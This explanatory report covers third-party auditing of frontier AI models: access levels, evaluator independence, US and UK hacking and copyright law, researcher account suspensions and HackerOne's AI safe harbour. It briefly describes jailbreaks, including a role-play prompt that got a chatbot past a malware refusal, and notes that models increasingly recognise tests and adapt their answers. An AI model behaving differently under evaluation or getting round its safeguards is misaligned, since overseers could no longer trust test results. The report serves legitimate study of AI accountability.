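# Third-party AI auditing: who can permit tests of an AI model, and what outsiders can verify

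## Who controls an AI model and who examines it

Third-party AI auditing is the examination of an AI system, or of the company that built it, by people who do not work for that company. Some examiners test how a model behaves, while others check the company's safety claims or review how it decides that a product is ready for release. Investors have long relied on outside auditors to check company accounts, and aviation and food production have similar systems, but outside auditing is less developed in AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) concluded that auditing in the full sense it proposes did not yet exist for the most capable models, although a small field of outside testers had developed around them.

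In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document at the White House with voluntary safety pledges, including one to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The document did not specify how the reviews should work, as Reuters noted in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, and much of that depends on who holds the model.

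### Closed models and the parties around them

A language model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model, alter it and examine its internal computations. Some companies publish their weights, and anyone with enough computing power can test these open-weight models on their own computers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private. These closed models stay on servers, and outsiders reach them over the internet through either a chat product such as ChatGPT or a programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send requests and receive answers.

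Outside researchers therefore study a closed model on the developer's terms. They need an account, which the developer can suspend, and must accept a contract that the developer wrote. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators encounter request limits too low for a proper experiment, updates that arrive midway and invalidate earlier results, and providers that substitute weaker versions of a model at busy times without notice. Testers often cannot detect such a substitution from outside.

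The developer is the company that trained the model. A deployer builds a product on it and may be a different company. Often there is also a cloud host between them, which owns the computers the model runs on. For example, under a partnership that Anthropic announced with the cloud host Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the consulting firm Accenture, businesses can run Anthropic's models on AWS and fine-tune them, which means training them further on the businesses' own data. The user types questions to the model, and an outside researcher may look like any other user until they start asking unusual ones.

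Suppose a bank builds a customer assistant in this way, and a researcher gets it to reveal something it should not. The fault may lie in the model or in the instructions and filters the bank put around it. Singapore AISI, a government testing institute, therefore advises evaluators of a finished system to access it as end users would and to ask which safeguards are in place. Anthropic can permit tests of its model but not of the bank's computers, and the bank cannot hand over the model's weights. Brundage and colleagues focus on developers because developers shape the basic behaviour of everything built on their models. They think an audit of a deployer is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

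### Why outsiders want in, and why developers hold back

A developer that judges its own product has a conflict of interest, since a bad result can delay a launch. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early to meet release dates. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, complained at a 2024 workshop that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). Government testers in the United States and Britain have found safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed. But outside evaluators are not always independent. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for the audit, and the auditor's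 objectivity suffered. METR, a prominent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, NPR reported.

Developers limit outside access to protect trade secrets, keep their systems secure and prevent misuse. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. One measure under discussion would stop an evaluator stationed at one company from working at another at the same time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, wants assessors to receive only the information they need, and to show that they can handle secrets before they receive any. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's controls. Misuse is hard to distinguish from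 research, because a tester checking whether a model will help with a cyberattack sends much the same requests as an attacker. A detailed account of a weakness can also help others exploit it. These are good reasons for some limits, but they do not determine where the limits should fall. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

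### Four separate permissions

An outsider who wants to test a model and tell the world about it may need four things.

- Legal authorisation is permission from someone with the legal power to give it. Without it, entering a computer system may break the law, whatever the motive.
- A contract that allows the test is a different matter. A person can hold a perfectly lawful account and still breach the terms of service by trying to provoke forbidden answers.
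- Technical access means the practical ability to do the work: a working login, the right version of the model, enough requests and enough time.
- The right to publish decides whether anyone else learns the result, and in how much detail.

An agreement from November 2026 gives Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, authorisation and unusually deep access to OpenAI's own systems, but limits what it can publish. OpenAI let a team of six from Apollo work inside the company for four months. Under the terms Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the team gets unreleased models, relevant training data, monitoring systems and conversations with OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish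 what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

### How far inside the model an examiner can see

Researchers grade technical access by how much of the model it exposes. Black-box access lets an examiner only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it assigned to different possible next words. White-box access exposes the weights, the architecture and the activations (the numbers the model computes while it processes a request). Brundage and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access to material around the model, such as training data, source code and internal documents, which an examiner can have without seeing the weights.

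Papers define these categories differently. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Brundage and colleagues class seeing it as grey-box access, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says black-box testers sometimes see it too. Brundage and colleagues also place custom fine-tuning outside the box, while the other paper places it under grey-box. RUSI, a British defence think tank, calls for a shared vocabulary for this reason in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026). Until there is one, readers can learn little from the term "grey-box" in a report's summary without a list of what the evaluators received.

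What a test can establish depends on the tester's level of access. If a black-box tester asks a model for help with a dangerous pathogen and it refuses, the model may lack the knowledge, or a safeguard may have blocked the answer. In the second case, someone who defeats the safeguard will get the answer. A "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, would help the tester distinguish the two cases, but only the developer can supply it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) points out the newer problem that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and adapt their answers, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

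At the start of 2026, most outside evaluators had only black-box access, and Brundage and colleagues found that they rarely if ever saw training data or model internals. On paper, OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo, METR and two other organisations go much further, offering source code and training checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages of training) where an evaluation needs them.

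### Who does the examining

Bogen (2025) observed in *Assessing AI* that people use "audit", "evaluation" and "red teaming" almost interchangeably. Red teaming, for example, is a method of deliberately trying to make a system fail, and either a company's own staff or outsiders can use it. Bogen suggests looking instead at who controls which systems are examined, what questions are asked and which findings are disclosed.

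In internal testing, the developer controls all of these. Its staff know the model best and have the deepest access to it. The company usually publishes a selection of their results in a "system card", a report that accompanies a new model.

Contractors add expertise without necessarily adding independence. A developer may hire biosecurity specialists to help design a test for its internal use, which the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation. The Forum distinguishes this from confirmation, where outsiders repeat or review the developer's own tests, and from robustness work, where they bring their own methods. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is hard to classify. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes independent evaluators who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Yet Anthropic chose the firm and pays it directly,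 according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, and NPR found that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers signed a letter asking that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the leading AI companies, a condition Accenture would have trouble meeting.

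In a negotiated third-party evaluation, a separate organisation brings its own methods and signs an access agreement with the developer. The developer has the stronger bargaining position. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before release, but received four. According to a standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, at least 20 are often necessary, so SecureBio cut the scope of its work. Contracts can also restrict what the evaluator reports. Reuters saw one that barred the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

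Much government testing also depends on the company's consent. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists ten members, including the European Union, Japan, Kenya and the United States, that are developing common methods, but these methods do not oblige a company to hand over a model. The US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works through voluntary agreements, as Tech Policy Press noted in May 2026. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Governments can also put pressure on companies in other ways. In June, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, and worked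 with the company on their security before they returned, Fortune (2026) reported. According to Semafor, the administration told companies that it would not publish its framework for such reviews, so the public could not easily judge them.

In the stricter sense, an audit checks stated claims or practices against a standard and ends in a conclusion that others can rely on. It need not involve testing. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, distinguishes generating facts, for example by attacking a safeguard to see whether it breaks, from analysing evidence that someone else produced. METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models was the second kind. Brundage and colleagues count it among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Shlegeris classes it as an assessment whose conclusions drew on private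 company information, and readers of such a review have to trust the reviewer's judgement as well as their honesty. Most reviews of this kind have been voluntary, and the laws that require audits, including Illinois's, are recent.

Researchers who have no agreement with the developer use ordinary accounts and public products. The company doesn't pick them, set their questions or edit their findings, and they are the most independent group on Bogen's scale. However, they usually get black-box access, and the terms of service may forbid the tests they want to run. ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* reported that in March 2024 more than 200 researchers asked AI companies for a "safe harbour", a promise to protect good-faith testing. Besides the risk of lawsuits, 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell'AI* described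 a more ordinary deterrent, which is that researchers whose accounts are closed may be unable to do other AI research that depends on them.

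## The legal and practical risks of testing without permission

Researchers who test a closed model without an agreement risk a lawsuit or the loss of their accounts, which a company can close within minutes and without going to court. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which accompanied the March 2024 appeal for a safe harbour, compared the policies of seven developers and drafted the promises the researchers wanted from developers. How much those promises would add depends on what the law already allows. Much of that law is American because most of the leading developers are American companies.

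### What counts as hacking

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA). It forbids obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access, and it applies to practically every computer on the internet. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and a company can sue, usually by showing a loss of at least $5,000. A claim under the Act requires, among other things, that the defendant accessed a computer without authorisation, according to the Harvard JOLT Digest, a law journal's online publication.

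For years, prosecutors and companies argued that anyone who broke a website's terms of service had exceeded their authorisation, which could be a federal crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Academics who study discrimination challenged this view in Sandvig v. Barr (2020). They wanted to create fictitious profiles on hiring websites to test whether the sites' algorithms treated people differently by race or sex, but the sites' terms banned false accounts. Judge John Bates, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled that breaching a public website's terms does not by itself violate the Act. He reasoned that otherwise every website owner could decide what counts as a crime. Because the academics' plan was therefore not a crime under the Act, he dismissed the case. Other courts do not have to follow a district court's ruling.

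The Supreme Court addressed the wider question a year later, in Van Buren v. United States (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. He had a valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not violated the Act. In the majority's reading, people exceed their authorisation when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases. Someone who is entitled to open a file does not violate the Act by opening it for a bad reason. In a footnote, the majority left open whether only a technical barrier can put information off limits or whether a contract can too.

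Neither case involved a language model. A researcher with a valid account who persuades a chatbot to write something offensive has used a service they had access to, but in a way the company dislikes. After Van Buren, that looks like a weak basis for a hacking charge. The basis looks stronger if the researcher gets the chatbot to reveal another customer's files, or uses it to break into the server behind it, because an ordinary account doesn't give access to either. Many cases will fall in between, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the legal analysis of attacks on AI models is complicated.

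The legal risk also depends on whether the company has told the researcher to stop. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that breaching a site's terms is not enough for liability under the Act, but that someone who continues after the owner has expressly withdrawn permission can be liable. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban therefore faces greater legal risk than one who has only breached the terms.

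In 2026 the Ninth Circuit returned to the Act in a dispute over Perplexity's web browser, which has an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) recounts Amazon's allegation that the assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, in breach of Amazon's terms. In March a district court granted an injunction because Amazon had not authorised the access, regardless of whether its customers had. The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on August 4. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the judges concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers.

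The ruling helps the makers of testing software more than the researchers who run it. A researcher who sends an automated tool to probe a product is in the same position as Amazon's customer and is responsible for the access. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the judges did not decide whether Perplexity had acted without authorisation or whether Amazon had shown the $5,000 loss. They also left Amazon's contract and tort claims open, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on security research from disclose.io.

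### What prosecutors have promised

In May 2022 the US Justice Department adopted a policy that federal prosecutors should not bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. *Policy Pulse* attributes the change to years of discussion between prosecutors and researchers, in which the department's Leonard Bailey played a large part. To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. They must also work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety. Under the policy, certain breaches of a website's terms do not justify charges on their own. One example is creating a fictional account on a hiring site, as the academics in Sandvig had planned to do.

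The policy is an instruction to the department's own lawyers, and the department can withdraw it. It gives defendants no defence in court, and it does not bind state prosecutors or companies that want to sue. It also concerns security, which is only part of what AI researchers study. Someone who gets a bank's chatbot to disclose passwords has found a security flaw, but the definition may not protect someone who checks whether a hiring assistant ranks women below men. Longpre and colleagues extend the definition to any unwanted behaviour that a company's usage policy normally forbids users to provoke, but prosecutors have not adopted their version.

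Some tests may be illegal for reasons unrelated to hacking. In some jurisdictions, knowingly prompting an image generator for certain material can be a crime, whatever the purpose. A company cannot waive the criminal law, so Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments issue guidance on such tests and, where appropriate, protect researchers who carry them out responsibly.

British law has a similar ban but protects researchers less. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer with intent to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. As passed, the Act contains no defence for good-faith research, so researchers depend on prosecutors' general discretion to drop cases that are not in the public interest. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on a defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities,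 provided they meet certain safeguards.

### Breach of contract, and OpenAI's accusation against a newspaper

A test can breach a contract even if it is not a crime. For example, OpenAI's terms of use in early 2024 barred users from bypassing its "protective measures or safety mitigations", which is a large part of red teaming. The rulings on the CFAA do not affect such a clause. If a user breaches it, the company can end the contract and close the account, or sue for damages. Contract damages normally compensate for actual losses, and a few hundred strange prompts cost a large company very little, so the company might win almost nothing by suing. But defendants in the United States usually pay their own legal fees even when they win, and a graduate student may not be able to afford a lawyer.

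A company might describe unwelcome testing as hacking, as OpenAI did in court. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles, and its complaint included long passages from its journalism that ChatGPT had reproduced. In February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the suit. It alleged that the Times had paid someone to hack its products, and that this person needed tens of thousands of attempts and used deceptive prompts that violated the terms of use. The Times answered that it had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying.

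OpenAI made this accusation while defending itself, and brought no hacking claim against the newspaper. In spring 2025 Judge Sidney Stein allowed the main copyright claims to proceed. At that stage a judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, so the decision did not settle whether the prompting amounted to hacking. By September 2026 the parties were moving towards summary judgment, in which a judge can decide issues without a trial, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Government Backs Fair Use For AI Training In OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. The episode is weak evidence about the law, but it gives researchers a reason for concern because OpenAI used the word "hack" for sending prompts through its product.

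### The copyright ban on breaking digital locks

Copyright law was another worry. Congress passed section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in 1998 to protect copyrighted works behind digital locks. The Library of Congress summarises the rule as making it generally unlawful to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to" such a work. The software in an AI product may be copyrighted, and companies surround it with logins, request limits and filters. If a filter legally counts as a lock, using a prompt to get past it could be illegal even if the researcher copies nothing.

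Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office. An existing exemption covers good-faith security research. In the round that ended in October 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another to cover research into bias in generative AI, which Weiss said could worsen problems involving race, gender and ethnicity, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). A group of academics and HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws, were among those who asked to extend it to other kinds of harmful output. An app industry association, film-disc licensing bodies and a coalition of creators objected that the proposal was too broad and that the petitioners had not identified any lock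 they needed to break.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) examines the barriers that researchers had described. The Register of Copyrights recommended denying the proposed exemption, largely because she thought the research did not violate section 1201.

- **Accounts.** A login system is a lock, but most district courts have held that someone who enters valid credentials does not circumvent it, even if they lack permission to use them. The Register applied this to researchers who breach the terms, and to those who open a new account after a ban.
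- **Request limits.** A researcher who waits longer between requests is complying with a limit. Switching between internet addresses did not appear to be circumvention either, although the evidence on this was thin.
- **Safeguards in the model.** Companies filter inputs and outputs, add hidden instructions to a user's prompt, and train models to refuse. A lock in the legal sense requires something like a key, whereas an almost unlimited variety of prompts will pass these safeguards.

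The reasoning on safeguards matters most for red teaming because it covers jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training. The Office considered an example in which a chatbot refused a question about malware but answered when the researcher put the same question inside a role-playing conversation. The Register saw no evidence that the system processed that prompt differently from any other. The prompt avoided the safeguard's purpose without disabling the safeguard. She reached a similar view of fine-tuning, because studies had found that even harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safety training.

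The Register's other reason was that an exemption would not have helped. Companies can restrict researchers because they own the platforms, and an exemption would not change that. She quoted Longpre and colleagues, who had written that legal protection alone does not stop account suspensions. A lawyer for the creators' coalition had made the same argument at a hearing, saying the Office could not protect anyone from liability for breach of contract. The Register also worried that an exemption might imply that similar research without one was illegal.

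The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which comments on these requests, agreed with the Register about accounts and request limits but disagreed about jailbreaks. It supported an exemption for AI trustworthiness research. Given this disagreement between federal bodies, a court could side with either. The Register's conclusions also apply only to the techniques she considered. She warned that breaking into a login system could violate section 1201 and other laws, and noted that she was not approving of researchers who open new accounts after a ban.

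Supporters of the petition responded fairly positively to its denial. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, in *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office*, called the rationale good news because the Office had said that common research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* said the ruling reduced the legal risk but fell short of the full protection researchers had requested.

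The Register invited researchers to return with better evidence in the next round, which is now under way. Petitions were due in August 2026, and in October the U.S. Copyright Office sorted the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). That overview does not list the classes, so AI research may or may not be among them. Supporters have until December 7, 2026 to submit their first comments and evidence, and opponents have until February 22, 2027. Petitioners have asked to renew the security research exemption, and the Register intends to recommend keeping every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which opponents have challenged.

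### How seven developers treated researchers in 2024

The Register concluded that company rules were the real obstacle. Longpre and colleagues compared the rules and access at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere as of March 2024. For each company's main system, they recorded whether outsiders could use an API, whether they could get more than the final output, and whether the company had a programme for researchers. They also looked for bug bounties and legal safe harbours. On enforcement, they checked, among other things, whether the company explained its decisions and whether users could appeal.

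The table shows what they found on explanations and appeals, next to the suspensions of researchers that they knew about.

| Company and system | Explained enforcement to users | Had an appeals process | Known to have suspended researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes | No | None reported |
| Anthropic (Claude 2) | No | No | Yes |
| Inflection (Inflection-1) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
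| Meta (Llama 2) | No | No | None reported |
| Midjourney (version 6) | No | Yes | Yes, the most |
| Cohere (Command) | No | No | None reported |

A "no" means the researchers found no evidence of the practice, so the company may have had a procedure it did not publish. Inflection was the only company with both an explanation and an appeal, but it had still suspended researchers.

Several companies promised not to sue people who reported flaws. These promises mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone else's account. They left out much of what AI researchers study, including jailbreaks and model-generated hate speech or misinformation. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so a researcher could follow every published rule and still lose the protection.

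Programmes for researchers did not solve the problem. Companies often did not tell applicants they had been rejected, and people in the field strongly suspected that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. Much outside testing therefore focused on Meta's open-weight Llama models, which researchers could test without risking the loss of an account. Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI's models were also popular with testers, partly because so many people used them, and that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

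### Documented suspensions and feared lawsuits

The best-documented suspensions are those of Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's co-authors. Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus were investigating whether Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material. After Southen reported the first results, Midjourney banned him. He created two more accounts to finish the project, and the company banned those too and kept the subscription fees. It also added a warning to its terms that users who tried to violate intellectual property rights could face legal action or a permanent ban. The terms also included the line "we're going to come find You", addressed to users who knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money. The U.S. Copyright Office considered these events and noted that Southen had still completed the work and that Midjourney had not threatened to sue him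 for opening new accounts.

Most of the other cases are harder to check. Longpre and colleagues state that OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection had also suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity. Readers therefore cannot tell how many suspensions there were, what the tests involved, or whether the companies restored the accounts. The U.S. Copyright Office had evidence of suspensions by one more company, the Chinese developer Baidu. A team comparing jailbreaks across chatbots left Baidu's Ernie out of its main study because repeated failed attempts led to suspension. The same team tested products from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble.

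The evidence on lawsuits mostly shows that researchers fear them. The petitioners gave the Copyright Office no concrete example of a company using section 1201 to threaten a researcher who had tested an AI model. Security researchers in other fields have faced threats under the CFAA, which helps explain the concern, but those cases do not show how AI companies behave. In the informal discussions that Longpre and colleagues summarise, people described delaying projects or choosing milder attacks to stay out of trouble, and some shared their findings only with close contacts. If this is common, the public learns less about the most serious flaws even though no company has sued anyone.

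There is no good estimate of how often legal uncertainty deters people from doing safety research. The paper acknowledges that its sample left out people who had decided against such research altogether, including those deterred by legal uncertainty, who are the most relevant to the question. The Register looked for specific examples of abandoned projects in the paper and found none. But researchers rarely document the ideas they drop, so the lack of examples is only modest evidence that the fear has little effect. There is better evidence that researchers risk losing their accounts.

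### The original proposal for two safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues proposed a separate promise for each risk. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would agree not to threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy (its published rules for testing and reporting flaws). The company would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any of its terms that forbid the research. Someone outside the company would make the final decision on whether the researcher acted in good faith.

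The promise covers only what the company controls. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would take steps to make it known that the research was done in good faith. For example, if a researcher tested the bank's customer assistant described earlier, the model's developer could vouch for the researcher but could not give up the bank's right to sue.

The technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts. A company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers who follow the rules, and would restore any account it had suspended by mistake. It could not restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests. In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the policy covers, avoid disrupting the service, and leave other people's data alone. They would also have to report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period,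 usually 90 days.

The main objection to a company promising not to penalize researchers is that research can look like misuse. Criminals can claim to be researchers, and a company that hesitates before suspending an account may give a real attacker more time.

Longpre and colleagues reply that a company can judge conduct afterwards, and that anyone who claims the safe harbour's protection has to show that they followed the disclosure rules. A criminal who sells malware will not have reported a flaw to the company and kept it confidential for 90 days. The safe harbour would therefore not protect them, and the company could still act against misuse.

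This reply works better for lawsuits than for account suspensions. Legal action takes months, which leaves time to establish what happened. An automated system has to decide whether to block an account while requests are still arriving, and if the model has already given a dangerous answer, a later finding of bad faith will not undo it. Longpre and colleagues accept that companies may need to review some exemptions in advance, or at least when a researcher complains of an unfair suspension. They suggest that companies let trusted universities or nonprofits approve researchers' accounts, or provide a transparent appeal. Approval in advance reduces the confusion, but it favours people with institutional connections. An independent artist such as Southen might have struggled to find a university to vouch for him, so an appeal would have suited him better.

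Rules that judge researchers' conduct afterwards also need the right criteria. In July 2026 Latvia published a draft law that would let security researchers probe the systems of certain essential organisations. *Policy Pulse* criticises it for making protection depend partly on outcomes, such as whether the test endangered a system's availability. A careful researcher could lose protection because a fragile system crashed. The rules that Longpre and colleagues propose depend more on what the researcher can control, such as reporting promptly and staying within scope.

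### What has changed since the study

The comparison of the seven developers is more than two years old, and companies often revise their terms, so researchers cannot rely on it to know what any of them permits today. Before it was published, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought it was still unclear which activities this protected.

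Some developers have also begun to pay for attacks that their ordinary terms prohibit. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for jailbreaks that defeat a model's safeguards across many topics. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that would get its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. These programmes authorise work for which researchers could otherwise lose their accounts, but the companies chose the participants and the questions, and OpenAI required participants to sign a confidentiality agreement. The programmes do little for someone who wants to study a different problem through an ordinary account and publish the result. HackerOne has since written a standard promise for such research, which companies can adopt for their own systems.

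## What one company's promise covers: HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

HackerOne released its standard promise to AI researchers on January 20, 2026, for the customers whose bug bounty programmes it runs. HackerOne (2026) presented it as a companion to the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, a 2022 text that protects people who look for ordinary security flaws. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen, the company's chief legal and policy officer, said AI needed a separate text because the Justice Department's policy on prosecutions had reassured security researchers but did not necessarily apply to all AI research. HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI and, without it, wanted companies to act themselves.

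### The promises, clause by clause

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* fits on a page, and "we" in it refers to the company that adopts it. The company first declares that it considers good-faith AI research to be authorised activity. In the United States, this may be the statement's most valuable sentence, because a company that has publicly authorised a kind of test will find it hard to bring a hacking claim over such a test.

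The promises that follow apply to research on an AI system the company owns or controls, and only if the researcher reports the work to the company while its programme is active. Someone who tests the system and goes straight to a newspaper has no protection. The statement includes no right to publish, so researchers have to look for that in the programme's disclosure rules.

The company agrees to waive, "on a limited basis", any term of service or usage rule that would interfere with the research, but the statement does not define the limit. For example, if the company's terms forbid users to make a chatbot ignore its instructions, the waiver allows a researcher to try. The statement also does not mention account suspensions, for which Longpre and colleagues had proposed a separate promise. A researcher could argue that a company cannot punish the breach of a rule it has waived, but an automated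 system may close the account first, and the statement provides no way to appeal.

The company also promises not to sue researchers or report them for good-faith work, even if they bypass technological measures that protect the system. This wording follows the copyright ban on breaking digital locks. The Copyright Office already thinks jailbreak prompts do not violate that ban, so the promise adds most when a researcher gets past a real lock, such as a login. Prosecutors can still act if they hear of the research from someone else.

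If someone else takes legal action, the company will take steps to vouch for the researcher's good faith, as requested in the 2024 proposal. The researcher must request this, and the company only has to share the information it has. It does not promise to pay for a lawyer or cover damages. GitHub, which hosts software code and runs its own bug bounty, makes a similar promise and warns researchers that it will not defend or compensate them if others sue. GitHub also promises that if a report affects another company, it will not pass on even anonymous details until it has told the researcher and obtained that company's written commitment not to sue or contact the police. HackerOne's text has no such step, though an adopter could add one.

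The AI safe harbour defines good-faith research much as the Justice Department does. The researcher must design the work to avoid harm, and use the results primarily to promote the security or safety of the system or its users. But the department's policy and the Gold Standard, which HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* explains, require the work to be done solely to deal with a security flaw. The AI version leaves out the word "solely" and extends to any potential flaw, vulnerability or unintended outcome. It can therefore cover a doctor who checks whether a hospital's chatbot gives worse advice to patients who write poor English, even though the test involves no break-in and the doctor may also hope to publish a paper about it.

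The reference to users could cause trouble for research on bias. When an employer screens job applications with AI, the user is the employer, not the applicants. A researcher who shows that the tool ranks women lower is mainly protecting the applicants, and might have to argue that a fairer system is also a safer one.

Security researchers would recognise most of the examples of possible bad faith, such as withholding findings until the company pays or taking sensitive data. A less familiar example is copying an AI system, for instance through training, to create a competing product. A university group that trains a small imitation of a chatbot to study its weaknesses would seem to be safe. A rival developer's researchers would be less clearly safe, because what they learn about a competitor's model can also improve their own.

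The statement does not name anyone to settle disagreements about good faith. In its guidance for customers, HackerOne advises companies not to decide the question alone, and says both sides should look to established best practice if they cannot agree. It also advises against withdrawing protection retroactively. But this advice is not in the text that a company adopts, so a researcher might struggle to hold a company to it.

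At the end of the statement, the adopter limits the promise by saying, "We are not able to authorize AI research on third-party AI systems." It adds that the promise does not bind third parties, and asks researchers to get in touch before doing anything the policy does not address. This limit has long existed in security research; GitHub, for example, tells researchers that it cannot authorise work in the name of other organisations. The limit matters more for AI because so many products run on a model that another company trained.

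### Which companies have adopted it

HackerOne enables the Gold Standard by default for new programmes, but a customer has to choose the AI version. A badge then appears on the programme's page, and the customer needs HackerOne's help to switch the protection off. Adopting the AI version does not change which systems the programme covers. A company could display the badge and still leave its chatbot out of the programme, so researchers need to check both the badge and the list of covered systems.

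The January announcement named no adopters, though it listed Anthropic, Goldman Sachs, General Motors and the US Department of Defense as organisations that trust HackerOne. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found the Gold Standard in 171 of the 590 programmes visible to an ordinary researcher account, or 29%, but did not count the AI version. pwnkit makes an automated hacking tool and kept its raw data private, so the figure is only a rough guide. If it is about right, most programmes had not adopted even the older promise after four years.

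pwnkit also searched the programmes' rules for restrictions on automated tools, and classed 131 of the 590 as banning them. Such bans matter to AI researchers, who often use a script to send thousands of prompts. The safe harbour lifts terms of service and usage policies, but it does not clearly lift the rules of the bounty programme itself.

Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but on May 7, 2026 the AI safe harbour and Gold Standard fields were both empty in the record of its public bug bounty. Anthropic (2026) had adopted the Gold Standard for an earlier disclosure programme, which it has since closed and merged into the bounty. In the current rules, Anthropic promises not to sue people who make a good-faith effort to follow its policy but, as in 2024, reserves the sole right to decide who has done so, which HackerOne's guidance advises against. Superhuman, the company behind the writing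 assistant Grammarly, tells researchers that it complies with the Gold Standard, but this doesn't show that it has adopted the AI version.

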